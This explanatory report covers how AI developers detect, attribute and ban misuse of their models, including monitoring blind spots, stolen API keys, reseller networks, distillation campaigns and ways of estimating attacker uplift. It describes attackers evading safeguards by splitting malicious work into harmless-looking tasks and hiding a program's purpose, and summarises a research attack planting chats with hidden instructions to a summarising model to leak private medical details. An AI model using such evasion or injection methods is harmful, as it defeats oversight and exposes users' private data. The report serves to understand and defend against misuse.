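Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it, in a limited way, to outsiders. In August 2026 Anthropic (2026) published results from a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the teams saw only the resulting categories. The answers depended heavily on how a team worded its question, and mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. Some categories turned out to describe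 forbidden uses. Anthropic passes such findings to its Safeguards team, so research on ordinary use can also produce leads. But as the pilot's appendix from Anthropic explains, the sample contained no business or API customers. (An API lets a customer's software send requests to the model directly.)

### Tips and open sources

Some leads come from outside the company. Anthropic found one Russian influence operation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. A Russian speaker in the Central African Republic was using Claude to write pro-Russian scripts for a local radio station, along with contracts that required the station's staff to be loyal to Russia. Most of the content looked like the work of a local journalist. The project's reporting added information missing from the content, including the station's origins and independent confirmation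 of who was involved.

A developer may see propaganda being drafted but can no longer see the text once it leaves the chat, so investigators also search public material themselves. In one case, the registration dates and shared hosting of roughly 70 supposedly independent news websites helped Anthropic connect them to one Claude account. Public records then helped show that hardly anyone had read the articles.

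Tips and open sources are also biased, because they mostly reveal operations that leave public traces. Anyone can see a fake news site, but the victim of a dating scam may tell nobody. This evidence may also arrive late, since a journalist can't report on an operation that is still being planned.

### Where monitoring fails

Every source described so far has gaps, and some threat actors deliberately stay inside them.

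Under **zero data retention**, a developer can still run automated checks while the model answers. But OpenAI's existing checks for these customers evaluate each interaction separately, according to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). This would make a case like GTG-15001 hard to detect, because the harm appeared only across many exchanges.

**Reseller networks** make it harder to trace a request to the person who wrote it. Anthropic found that, in one ten-day period, Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought that Moonshot's Kimi model was answering. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance-camera data about a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic could read the request, but the account it came from belonged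 to Moonshot's network, so banning that account would not have banned the customer.

**Stolen API keys** make an attacker look like a paying customer. An API key is a secret code that a program sends with each request so that the developer knows whom to bill, and careless programmers sometimes leave one in software they publish. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist, labelled GTG-50029, built a scanner that searched public software packages for exposed keys and tested whether they worked. The hacktivist switched between the working keys throughout a month-long campaign, so the requests mixed with those of the keys' owners. The campaign targeted 42 organisations, mainly European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, and the hacktivist got into at least 14 of them.

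A developer can look for sudden changes in how a customer's API key is used. If a shop's customer-service program begins to probe political parties' websites, somebody has probably stolen its key. The change is harder to spot when the key's owner is a security company that probes websites every day.

GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, sold what it called cheap Claude access. It secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and installed software that stole their Anthropic login details, which it then sold to other resellers. An account involved in misuse may therefore belong to a victim of this kind of theft. Anthropic also couldn't have monitored customers' requests to the fake service, because they never reached Claude.

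**Dividing work** into small tasks can hide spyware as well as weapons software. An Iranian threat actor building phishing pages and spyware used free accounts across 16 organisations and broke the projects into harmless-looking web-development tasks. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the work arrived in small pieces. Looking at the whole account helps only if the pieces are in that account or in others that investigators have linked to it.

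Threat actors can also divide their work among models from different companies. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, a small model from another provider to suggest replies for its hired workers, and an image-editing model for profile pictures. Each provider could see only its own part, so Anthropic shared its findings with the others.

When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer can see what they do with it. A consultant who was probably working for Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform ran on the service's own computers with a local model. Anthropic could ban the consultant and stop Claude from helping with further development, but it couldn't see or stop the surveillance.

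Because of these gaps, a fall in detected misuse could mean that threat actors have moved to stolen keys and local models. A developer can test part of its monitoring by having its own staff imitate a known operation and counting how many of their accounts the system finds. There is no comparable test for methods that nobody has discovered.

### How much should developers keep?

Developers argue for keeping data because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* uses this argument to justify special rules for its most capable models, which in late November 2026 were the Mythos and Fable models from version 5 to version 5.2. By default, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from these models for at least 30 days and then deletes them, unless it needs them for a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. Automated systems review the stored data.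 This could preserve most of the evidence of a month-long campaign like the hacktivist's, if somebody noticed the campaign before Anthropic deleted the early requests.

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the rules took effect on 9 June 2026 and left consumer plans unchanged. Business customers objected. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* explained that the requirement overrode zero-retention agreements that companies had negotiated, and that they could not opt out while using the covered models. Anthropic promised to log every time a person looked at the data and to use the data only for safety.

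Less than three months later, Anthropic partly relaxed its data retention requirement. The default is still 30 days, though the title of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* suggests a complete change. For a limited time, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal business applications. Anthropic plans to move these customers to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it is introducing in phases from autumn 2026. Automated monitoring will continue under this system, but customers will be able to keep the stored data in cloud infrastructure they control. Anthropic's older and less capable models keep their existing terms, which can include zero data retention.

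OpenAI kept zero data retention for its most advanced models. In August 2026 it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Customers who use the system must provide storage that they control. OpenAI reserves the right to exclude particular models from zero data retention.

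Monitoring threatens privacy because people describe illnesses to chatbots, upload contracts and ask for advice about divorces. A stored conversation can leak, a court can demand it, and an employee can read it. Because of false alerts, reviewers in the earlier example would read about 1,000 innocent conversations to find 86 malicious ones. Many of the innocent conversations might be about sensitive matters, because those matters set off detectors.

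In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Anthropic promises that its staff get no access to raw conversations when they use Clio's summaries to research broad patterns. But when Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it turns off some privacy protections, including the minimum cluster size, and authorised staff can trace results back to accounts and read flagged conversations. It has to do this to ban anyone, but users who know only about the research version could easily believe that staff can't read their conversations.

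The research version has weaknesses too. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a copy of Clio that the researchers ran themselves. In their scenario, the attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the person's illness. The attacker plants chats that mention the same details, so that the clustering program groups them with the target's chat. The planted chats also contain hidden instructions for the summarising model to include the target's private information in its description of the cluster. The attacker plants one chat fewer than the minimum cluster size, so a description appears only if the target's chat has joined the cluster.

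The attack recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, and when it produced a confident answer, the answer was almost always right. The targets were invented patients, and fewer were vulnerable when the researchers mixed them with more conversations. Against the real service, an attacker might have to plant millions of chats for enough of them to end up in the sample. Outside auditors of Anthropic's pilot failed to identify any user, but Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't cover attackers who plant conversations. They point out that malicious actors reportedly already send chats to Claude on that scale.

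Their attack is a reason to publish less detailed summaries and adopt formal privacy guarantees, but it isn't a strong argument against keeping conversations for 30 days, which carries the more familiar risks of theft and snooping. Anthropic's published cases don't yet show how much the 30-day rule helps, because nearly all involved weaker models that the rule doesn't cover.

Letting the customer control storage looks like a reasonable compromise for a hospital or a bank, where the most likely threat is a dishonest employee or a stolen key. It is much less reassuring when the customer is a reseller, because the business under suspicion would hold the evidence.

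## How do investigators work out who is behind an account, and do bans work?

An account usually has a name, an email address and a payment card attached, but a careful threat actor will have faked or stolen all three. Investigators learn more from how the user connects, what they ask for, and which other accounts resemble theirs.

### From one account to a group

Investigators often first link accounts through shared infrastructure. Two accounts that connect through the same privately rented server probably belong to people who know each other. Anthropic found a second cluster of accounts this way in GTG-14022, a Chinese operation that had Claude write government briefings about dissidents. A payment card used to pay for six accounts also links them, even if the name on it belongs to a victim of theft.

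Reused text or code can reveal what kind of actor is behind an account. One user had Claude write batches of 50 tweets praising a Kenyan minister and used the same template, word for word, to advertise shops under a marketing persona. That suggests a hired marketer more than a party activist, though Anthropic never learned who the user was or who had paid for the tweets.

Investigators can use working hours and language to estimate where an account's users are. OpenAI banned a small set of accounts that had asked about US federal buildings and drafted emails from a supposed consultancy in Hong Kong. The users were mostly active during business hours in mainland China, but Hong Kong is in the same time zone, so this did not rule it out. A more useful clue was that they typed in simplified Chinese characters, the standard on the mainland, whereas people in Hong Kong typically use traditional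 ones. OpenAI concluded that the users were probably on the mainland, although someone who had moved from the mainland to Hong Kong would have typed the same way.

Some users reveal who they are. The people running three Iranian propaganda operations used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to reach Claude, but repeatedly named their institutions, locations and jobs in conversation. They had a practical reason, since a model writes a better ministry memo when the prompt names the ministry.

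One shared trait is rarely enough to put accounts in the same group. Suppose that out of a developer's 10 million accounts, 5,000 use the same commercial VPN server as a flagged account, and 1,000 contain the same odd line of code. If the two traits are unrelated, about 0.5 accounts would be expected to have both by chance (10 million × 0.0005 × 0.0001), so an investigator who finds twelve has almost certainly found a group. But if the line comes from a free tool whose instructions recommend that VPN, hundreds of strangers could have both traits.

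### What the labels and confidence levels mean

Investigators use a GTG label to name a cluster of activity before they know who is behind it. If the actor returns with new accounts, investigators can add the new evidence to the same file. A label may cover one person or several units. GTG-14021, for example, covers a police analyst, a police academy student and a local state security bureau in China. The three appear to have worked separately on similar surveillance.

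Anthropic doesn't explain the numbers in the actor labels in its September 2026 report, but most seem to follow a pattern. Labels for actors in China begin with 1, Russia with 2 and Iran with 3, and a second digit of 7 goes with weapons work. If so, a label already includes a judgement about the actor's country.

Other companies use their own names for these groups, so one group can have several. Google's lists go back further than Anthropic's. *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (Hultquist, 2026) mentions that Google's Mandiant attributed a recent break-in at a financial technology firm to UNC1069, a North Korean group active since at least 2018. An investigator with eight years of records can compare a new case with many old ones.

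Investigators usually state their confidence as low, medium or high, and the level can differ between conclusions in the same case. In GTG-14022, Anthropic had high confidence that the two clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that the actor was a contractor rather than a government office. Anthropic doesn't attach percentages to these levels, so readers can't tell whether "medium" means 60% or 80%.

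Investigators set a confidence level by asking whether they would expect the same evidence under a rival explanation. In the case GTG-14010, someone used Claude to try to recruit informants with access to Uyghur units in the Syrian army. The user wrote in Chinese and pursued the Chinese state's priorities, but these facts don't help to distinguish an officer of Chinese state security from a contractor working for it, since both would do so. The user also drafted bids and brochures to sell surveillance systems to government offices, which a contractor has far more reason to do. Anthropic concluded with low confidence that the user was a contractor.

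### Finding the person or the sponsor

Investigators may learn a great deal about the people at the keyboard and little about who they work for, or the reverse.

In the GTG-20006 case, Anthropic knew that the actor spoke Russian and used the handle "JackPoterz", but the evidence for state espionage came mainly from the targets and methods. The actor scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations, copied mailboxes from makers of drone components, and targeted the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. A criminal might steal a mailbox to sell, but would have little reason to spend several days working out the design of a drone's vision system, as this actor did. Other thefts, such as that of more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African authority, could equally have been the work of a criminal.

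The hotel Wi-Fi attacks also matched a method that Microsoft had described in July under the name CaptiveCrunch, which added evidence from outside Anthropic. A shared method is weaker evidence than a shared server, because other attackers can copy a method. Even a firm link to Russian intelligence would not show which service was responsible, and this may be why Anthropic worded its link to Midnight Blizzard so cautiously.

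Anthropic placed the operators of GTG-10007 in Changsha, China, and identified two of them as undergraduates at a Hunan university's computing school. One had interned at the security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. The group targeted about fifty organisations, and one of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month.

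It is less clear whom the students were working for. Anthropic calls the operation espionage, and the group's AI agents collected public military documents that would interest a government. But when the operators broke into networks by hand, all of their victims were in China, which would be unusual targets for foreign spies. Students who wanted to impress an employer might also look for flaws in security products and practise on nearby networks. Anthropic doesn't name a state client, and the published evidence fits either explanation.

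The drone programmers in GTG-27005 claimed to have funding from Russia's Ministry of Defence and two state technology funds. Anthropic could not verify this and judged them to be a small freelance team with ties to a regional university. The ordinary freelance work on eight of their nine accounts supports that judgement, because a ministry laboratory would be unlikely to take on so many civilian jobs. The team could still have won a grant, or pretended to have one to attract clients. Its loyalties are easier to establish, because its software treated Russian equipment as friendly and its demonstrations used a strike point in Ukraine's Donetsk region.

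In GTG-17001, the user claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence industry. This was hard to believe because the user was using Claude to write a Chinese-language proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system and a specification meant to win a Chinese defence manufacturer's approval. Anthropic concluded that the user was associated with a Chinese manufacturer that hoped to supply the navy, but it could not attribute the work to a specific entity.

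Anthropic could ban the account anyway, because its rules forbid weapons development and any use from China. A ban requires evidence of what the user did, and perhaps of where they were. Publicly accusing a company or a government requires much more evidence, because a mistake could harm people who had nothing to do with the account.

### Checking a user's claims against events

A user's own description of an operation is valuable evidence if investigators can check it. OpenAI could check some of what it learned from the user who wanted a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused to help. About two weeks later, at the end of October 2025, one of the user's status reports mentioned a new hashtag that called Takaichi a "right-wing symbiont".

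OpenAI's investigators found the hashtag in a small number of posts on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October. The memes posted with it attacked Takaichi over far-right links and American tariffs, two of the themes in the user's plan. Hardly anyone outside the operation would have known such an obscure hashtag, so the match is strong evidence that the user had inside knowledge. An X account that used the hashtag in November had also posted insults in January in reply to Teacher Li, a Chinese dissident whom the user described as a target.

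Other matches are weaker evidence because they involve details that were already public. The user wrote that operators had spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, but Voice of America had reported in 2023 on the false claims of his death. The user also described a website that OpenAI had publicly linked in 2024 to Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda network that Meta had attributed to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

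That links the user to the website, the website to Spamouflage, and Spamouflage to the police. If investigators are 90% sure of each link and have no other evidence, they should be only about 73% sure that all three hold. OpenAI also had the user's status reports, which described police operations in detail.

Much of what the user claimed remains unverified, including a staff of 300 in one province and operators who posed as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could neither prove nor disprove all of the claims. People who write status reports for their superiors have a reason to exaggerate. But this user also recorded that fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms had received over 300 shares or comments, and few people would invent such a poor result. It also fits OpenAI's finding that no video on the YouTube channel it found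 had more than four views.

### When skill and account ownership mislead

Investigators can no longer rely on an attack's sophistication to tell whether a state is behind it. For decades they took a sophisticated attack as a sign of a state and a crude one as a sign of amateurs, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Suppose states carry out 10 of every 100 attacks, and 8 of those 10 are sophisticated, compared with 2 of the other 90. A sophisticated attack then has an 80% chance of coming from a state. If AI tools make 40 of the other 90 attacks equally sophisticated, that chance falls to 17%.

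Anthropic argues that intent now distinguishes state attackers from others better than skill does. But intent is hard to observe, so investigators mostly infer it from the choice of targets. Targets may not show who is responsible, because a patriotic volunteer may choose the same ones as a spy service, and a spy service may hire criminals.

AI weakens some other clues too. Hours of activity reveal less about an account's owners when agents run on a schedule, and GTG-10007's agents continued to work while their owners were away. A model can also hide an attacker's native language from the victim. The user in GTG-14010 knew no Arabic but sent messages in Syrian dialect. Unlike the victim and the police, the developer can see the Chinese instructions that produced the Arabic.

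Stolen API keys create a different problem, because the account records lead investigators to the key's owner instead of the attacker. Anthropic describes how hackers linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole AI keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

A sudden change in how an API key is used could mean that someone stole it or that a dishonest employee is misusing it, so investigators may have to ask the owner. Some attacks may also trace back to an AI agent that nobody told to attack. If the key was stolen, banning the account cuts off the victim, and the attacker can switch to another stolen key.

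### The distillation campaigns and the replies

Bans are less likely to stop large companies, which can afford to replace the accounts they lose. Since February 2026, Anthropic has accused seven Chinese AI developers of illicit distillation and says it has high confidence in these attributions. It gives totals for five of them, but the periods covered differ greatly in length, so the daily averages are easier to compare.

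| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

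Even if Anthropic has identified the right companies, it may have divided the traffic between them incorrectly. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the same proxy services sell to many customers. Investigators therefore have to look at the content of each exchange, as well as the account that sent it, to attribute it to the right company.

Alibaba did not immediately respond when Anthropic first accused it in a June letter to US senators, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, a Reuters report published by Euronext. Chen and Zhang (2026) also had no reply from the company in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published in China's state-run Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime,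 who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's technology. In September, Anthropic accused SenseTime as well. Neither CyberScoop's report on the September accusations nor The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* includes a reply from Alibaba or Zhipu.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected American claims that Moonshot had distilled US models to build Kimi K3. According to the summary accompanying CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models at all, but also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. Beijing also rejected an advisory from US agencies that named six Chinese firms, according to The Next Web.

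The argument that distillation is common doesn't rebut the accusation about fraudulent accounts. Outsiders have little evidence for judging the flat denial of that accusation, because Anthropic describes how the campaigns worked in much more detail than how it tied the accounts to each company. The US advisory offers some support for the accusation, although the agencies may have relied partly on what American developers told them.

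Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the dispute. Its June letter asked Congress to penalise the Chinese companies and close loopholes that give them access to advanced chips, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it trained its models on books from pirate libraries. The settlement has no bearing on who ran the accounts, though it may make Anthropic's complaint look hypocritical.

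### Do bans hold?

According to Anthropic, bans didn't stop Alibaba for long. When Anthropic banned the nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts.

The bans appear to have achieved little by the summer, judging by Anthropic's own figures. In its June letter, Anthropic reported 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. It later gave a total of 151 million. Even if that total includes all the exchanges in the letter, about 122 million took place in the eight weeks to the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. Either the campaign's daily traffic more than tripled after Anthropic discovered it, or Anthropic at first missed most of the traffic.

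Other actors also came back. Music Business Worldwide lists DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as the targets of Anthropic's first accusations in February, and all three appear again in the September report. A reseller that served biologists regained access within days of a ban.

Anthropic reports that Zhipu's researchers wanted to copy the hacking abilities of leading American models and tried Anthropic's Fable first. They gave up on Fable because its safeguards made the results worse, and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. Fable's safeguards led Zhipu to stop using it, but Zhipu could still collect training data from other models.

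Developers can make such moves harder by warning one another. Anthropic found the Kenyan tweet writer after OpenAI shared a tip about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation, according to Music Business Worldwide, though Anthropic argues that antitrust rules make such sharing harder.

A ban can also come too late to stop an actor from benefiting. By the time Anthropic banned a group of missile engineers in Yemen, the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

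Even a ban that fails to stop an actor can make misuse more expensive. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Suppose each account costs $20 to create. An account banned after a week would add about a third of a cent to the cost of each exchange, and one banned after a day would add about 2.4 cents. The higher price may deter a lone fraudster even if a large company would accept it.

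Actors can keep accounts open longer by using each one less. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts averaged fewer than six requests a day each, which is less than many ordinary users send.

For this reason, Anthropic tries to trace proxy accounts to the organisation behind them and act against the whole group at once. This also gives the actor less chance to learn which accounts escaped notice and why. However, the misuse may continue during the investigation. Anthropic also builds detectors for an actor's habits. It did this after banning a Bangladeshi producer of fake news who had rotated through 29 accounts and whom it expected to return.

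Nobody can calculate from the published cases how often bans succeed, because a developer has nothing to report whether a banned actor gives up or returns unnoticed. Anthropic writes that its bans in the weapons cases "shut down the whole operation", but it could ban only the accounts it had linked to each actor. Developers could publish how long banned actors take to reappear and how much they do before the next ban. These figures would be more informative than the number of accounts banned, which goes up whenever an actor opens more accounts.

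## How do developers judge how much the model helped an attacker?

To decide which safeguards to strengthen, a developer needs to know how much its model helped an attacker. That is hard to judge from a chat log, which records what the attacker did with the model but not what they would have done without it.

A conversation could look identical whether the model saved an attacker time, saved them money or made the attack possible. Suppose the gang that attacks hospitals spends ten minutes getting a model to write a script that copies files off a server. If a member could have written the script in an afternoon, the model saved an afternoon's work. If the gang would otherwise have bought one for $300, the model saved it $300. If nobody in the gang could have written or bought one, the attack would have stopped at that step without the model.

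The answer also depends on what the attacker would use instead of the model. Anthropic describes uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, but someone who loses access to Claude can often switch to another model. In Anthropic's tests, simulated drones running software written by Opus 5 hit a parked car in 80% of launches, compared with 15% for the open-weight model Kimi K3. Opus 5 therefore adds up to 80 percentage points for someone with no other way to write the software, but 65 for someone who already has Kimi K3. The two models did about equally well at sorting people in an invented protest movement by their value to an investigator, so a Kimi K3 user would gain almost nothing from Opus 5 on that task.

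Investigators can partly infer what a user could have done without the model. The user's mistakes are one clue. In October 2025, OpenAI described Chinese-language operators who discussed the finer points of encrypting their malware's traffic but still protected it with a single fixed key. OpenAI judged their development work competent but unsophisticated. The model's known limits are another clue. Anthropic judged that Claude had given one bird flu researcher mainly clerical help, partly because the weaker models involved could not do expert-level biology.

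These are still estimates. Controlled trials directly compare how people do on a task with and without a model, but they involve different people from those in the chat logs.

### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. It does not define depth precisely, but the term seems to cover how far attackers get into a target and how much specialist work they can do.

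| Measure | Example from September 2026 | What a comparison would require |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours | How long similar break-ins took them before |
| Scale | GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor, attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days | How many it could have attacked by hand |
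| Depth | One hacktivist built a search engine over tens of millions of rows of leaked and stolen data, which let people look up a political movement's supporters by name | Whether the hacktivist could have built it alone or paid someone to |

Anthropic's baseline rests mostly on its investigators' judgement that such campaigns would have needed a team a year earlier. The judgement is credible for the attacks on thirty companies, because the actor repeated one working method with small changes, which is slow to do by hand. The three-hour break-in is weaker evidence, since a skilled intruder with a powerful stolen token might have been just as fast without AI.

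Developers can't judge how much a model helped an attacker by counting the steps the model carried out alone. Anthropic found that a human had directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, and it treats autonomy and harm as separate questions.

### Scales from other fields

Developers also place cases on existing scales, although nobody designed these to measure a model's contribution.

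**MITRE ATT&CK** is a catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by MITRE, an American nonprofit. It lists 14 tactics, or aims, such as getting into a network or stealing data, and hundreds of techniques for achieving them. Investigators can use it to record which steps a model helped with, but this record doesn't show whether those steps were hard for that attacker.

**Technology readiness levels** run from 1, when researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, when a system has worked in real use. Anthropic used them to rate the drone systems of the Russian freelance team, which had loaded code onto real circuit boards but tested its swarm only in simulation. If a project advances from level 3 to level 5 while its engineers use Claude, the uplift depends on how far they would have got without it. It is two levels only if they would have stayed at level 3, and a month of saved time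 if they would have reached level 5 a month later anyway.

Anthropic rated the network of roughly 70 fake news websites 2 on the **Breakout Scale** for propaganda, although the network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic rated the Russian operation in the Central African Republic 4 because a radio station broadcast the content every day. The Wagner Group had created and funded that station in 2017, so little of its audience can be attributed to Claude.

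### What 832 banned accounts show

Single cases can't show what attackers usually do with a model. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and investigators had found the accounts. The researchers chose banned accounts with enough detail to code, rather than sampling at random.

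For each account, the team summarised the activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, with a median of 16 techniques per account.

| What the actor used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
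| Disabling or weakening security tools | about 55% |
| Hiding malicious code inside legitimate programs | 30.3% |
| Moving from one compromised machine to others | 6.5% |

Most of these actors used Claude to prepare for an attack, and few used it to find their way around a victim's network. In the hospital example, most got help with steps before the bottleneck.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

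- **Threat** (up to 35 points) covers the actor's intent, technical skill and efforts to avoid detection, along with other threat intelligence. Claude grades the skill from the actor's prompts and use of tools.
- **Vulnerability** (up to 35 points) covers how well the model could help with the request and how the actor reached it. The API and Claude Code, a coding agent that can run commands itself, earn the most points because they make automation easier.
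- **Impact** (up to 30 points) covers actual or potential harm, as judged by classifiers and investigators.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead. An actor with 30 points for threat, 25 for vulnerability and none for impact scores 55, so the investigators' list still includes someone who has built working malware but not yet used it. The researchers accept that the score therefore doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

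The score is more useful for deciding which accounts to investigate first than for measuring uplift, although developers sometimes interpret it as a measure of uplift. Suppose two people get the same malware from Claude, but only one of them announces a plan to rob a bank and hides behind proxies. That person scores higher, though the model helped both equally. Skill also adds points, even though a skilled attacker may need the model least.

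### Does orchestration matter more than skill?

Guru and colleagues claim that orchestration now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. Orchestration means building software around a model so that the model can chain the stages of an attack with little human help.

Fairly direct evidence suggests that skill explains little of the score. The researchers removed skill from the score and found a correlation of only 0.28 between skill and what remained, so skill accounts for about 8% of the remaining variation. The number of techniques an actor used had a similarly weak correlation, 0.27. But Claude's grades may measure skill poorly, since prompts reveal less about a user's ability when the model writes most of the code. Noisy grades would produce a weak correlation even if skill mattered a lot.

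There is much less evidence for orchestration. ATT&CK has no category for it, so the team could not label it in each account and compare it with the score. The argument relies largely on GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The campaign scored 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk actors used more than 30.

Movement between compromised machines was the closest thing to orchestration that the team measured. The 54 actors who used Claude for this averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole group, and no other technique was as strong a marker of high risk. Some of that gap probably comes from the scoring method, because an attacker who is already inside a network tends to score higher for impact.

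In the campaigns that Anthropic reported in September 2026, several very different actors used similar multi-agent systems, which gives the claim some support. This shows that orchestration has spread, but not that it predicts harm better than an attacker's skill does.

### What a sample of caught accounts can't show

The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are moving towards riskier work, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

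Better detection could in principle produce the whole rise. Suppose that 1,000 attackers are active in each half of the year, and that 400 of them are medium-risk or higher both times. In the first half, the developer catches 15% of those 400 and 20% of the other 600, which gives 60 and 120 accounts, so a third of the sample is medium-risk or higher. If it catches 38% of the riskier group in the second half and still 20% of the rest, it finds 152 and 120 accounts, and the share rises to 56% even though the mix of attackers hasn't changed.

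For better detection alone to explain the rise, detection of the riskier group would have to improve two and a half times in six months. That is a large improvement, so at least some of the rise is probably real. The techniques also shifted slightly in the direction the researchers describe. Observations of actors looking up accounts on a target's systems rose by 8.9%, while those of tool-building fell by 12%. However, the score also depends on how capable the model is, so the same request could score higher after Anthropic released a better model.

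The study has other limits. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. If so, the data understate what the most capable attackers do. Because the study required detail about each account, it also over-represents accounts that revealed a lot before Anthropic banned them. It counts each account as one actor, although one person can hold many. It also has no comparison group of similar attackers without AI, so it can show what people used Claude for but not how much Claude helped them.

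Victims' records cover attackers whom no AI company caught. Verizon, the American telecoms company, included an 11-month version of Anthropic's analysis in its annual report on data breaches. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches, making flaws a more common entry point than stolen credentials for the first time. Verizon adds that AI has cut the time such attacks take from months to hours. But a breached company usually can't tell whether a model wrote the code used against it, so these records are better evidence that attacks have changed than of how much AI contributed to the change.

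### The missile engineers in Yemen

It is hard to judge how much a model helped an attacker even when investigators know what the model did, as in the case Anthropic labels GTG-87001. A group in northern Yemen was running three weapons programmes: a guided rocket, a multistage ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres at more than five times the speed of sound.

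The group used Claude Code in place of human software engineers, according to Anthropic. For the rocket, Claude adapted an open-source autopilot to run on a flight computer about as powerful as a phone. It wrote software to estimate the rocket's position and steer it, tuned the settings, and ran a flight simulation. The engineers ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the first one's code. For the ballistic missile, Claude worked on trajectory simulations and flight-control algorithms, according to Outlook India's *How A Yemen-Based Houthi Weapons Cell Used Claude To Develop Missile Software?*

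Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests. Like the other weapons groups, the engineers split their work across sessions. They also hid what the software was for.

They then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours they asked Claude to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they deployed a working weapon.

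The model may have given the group uplift even though the launch failed. A rocket can fail because of its motor or fins as well as its software, and the group may have reached a test flight much sooner than it would have without the model. The group's return to Claude doesn't prove that it depended on the model, since people also return to tools that only save them a few hours.

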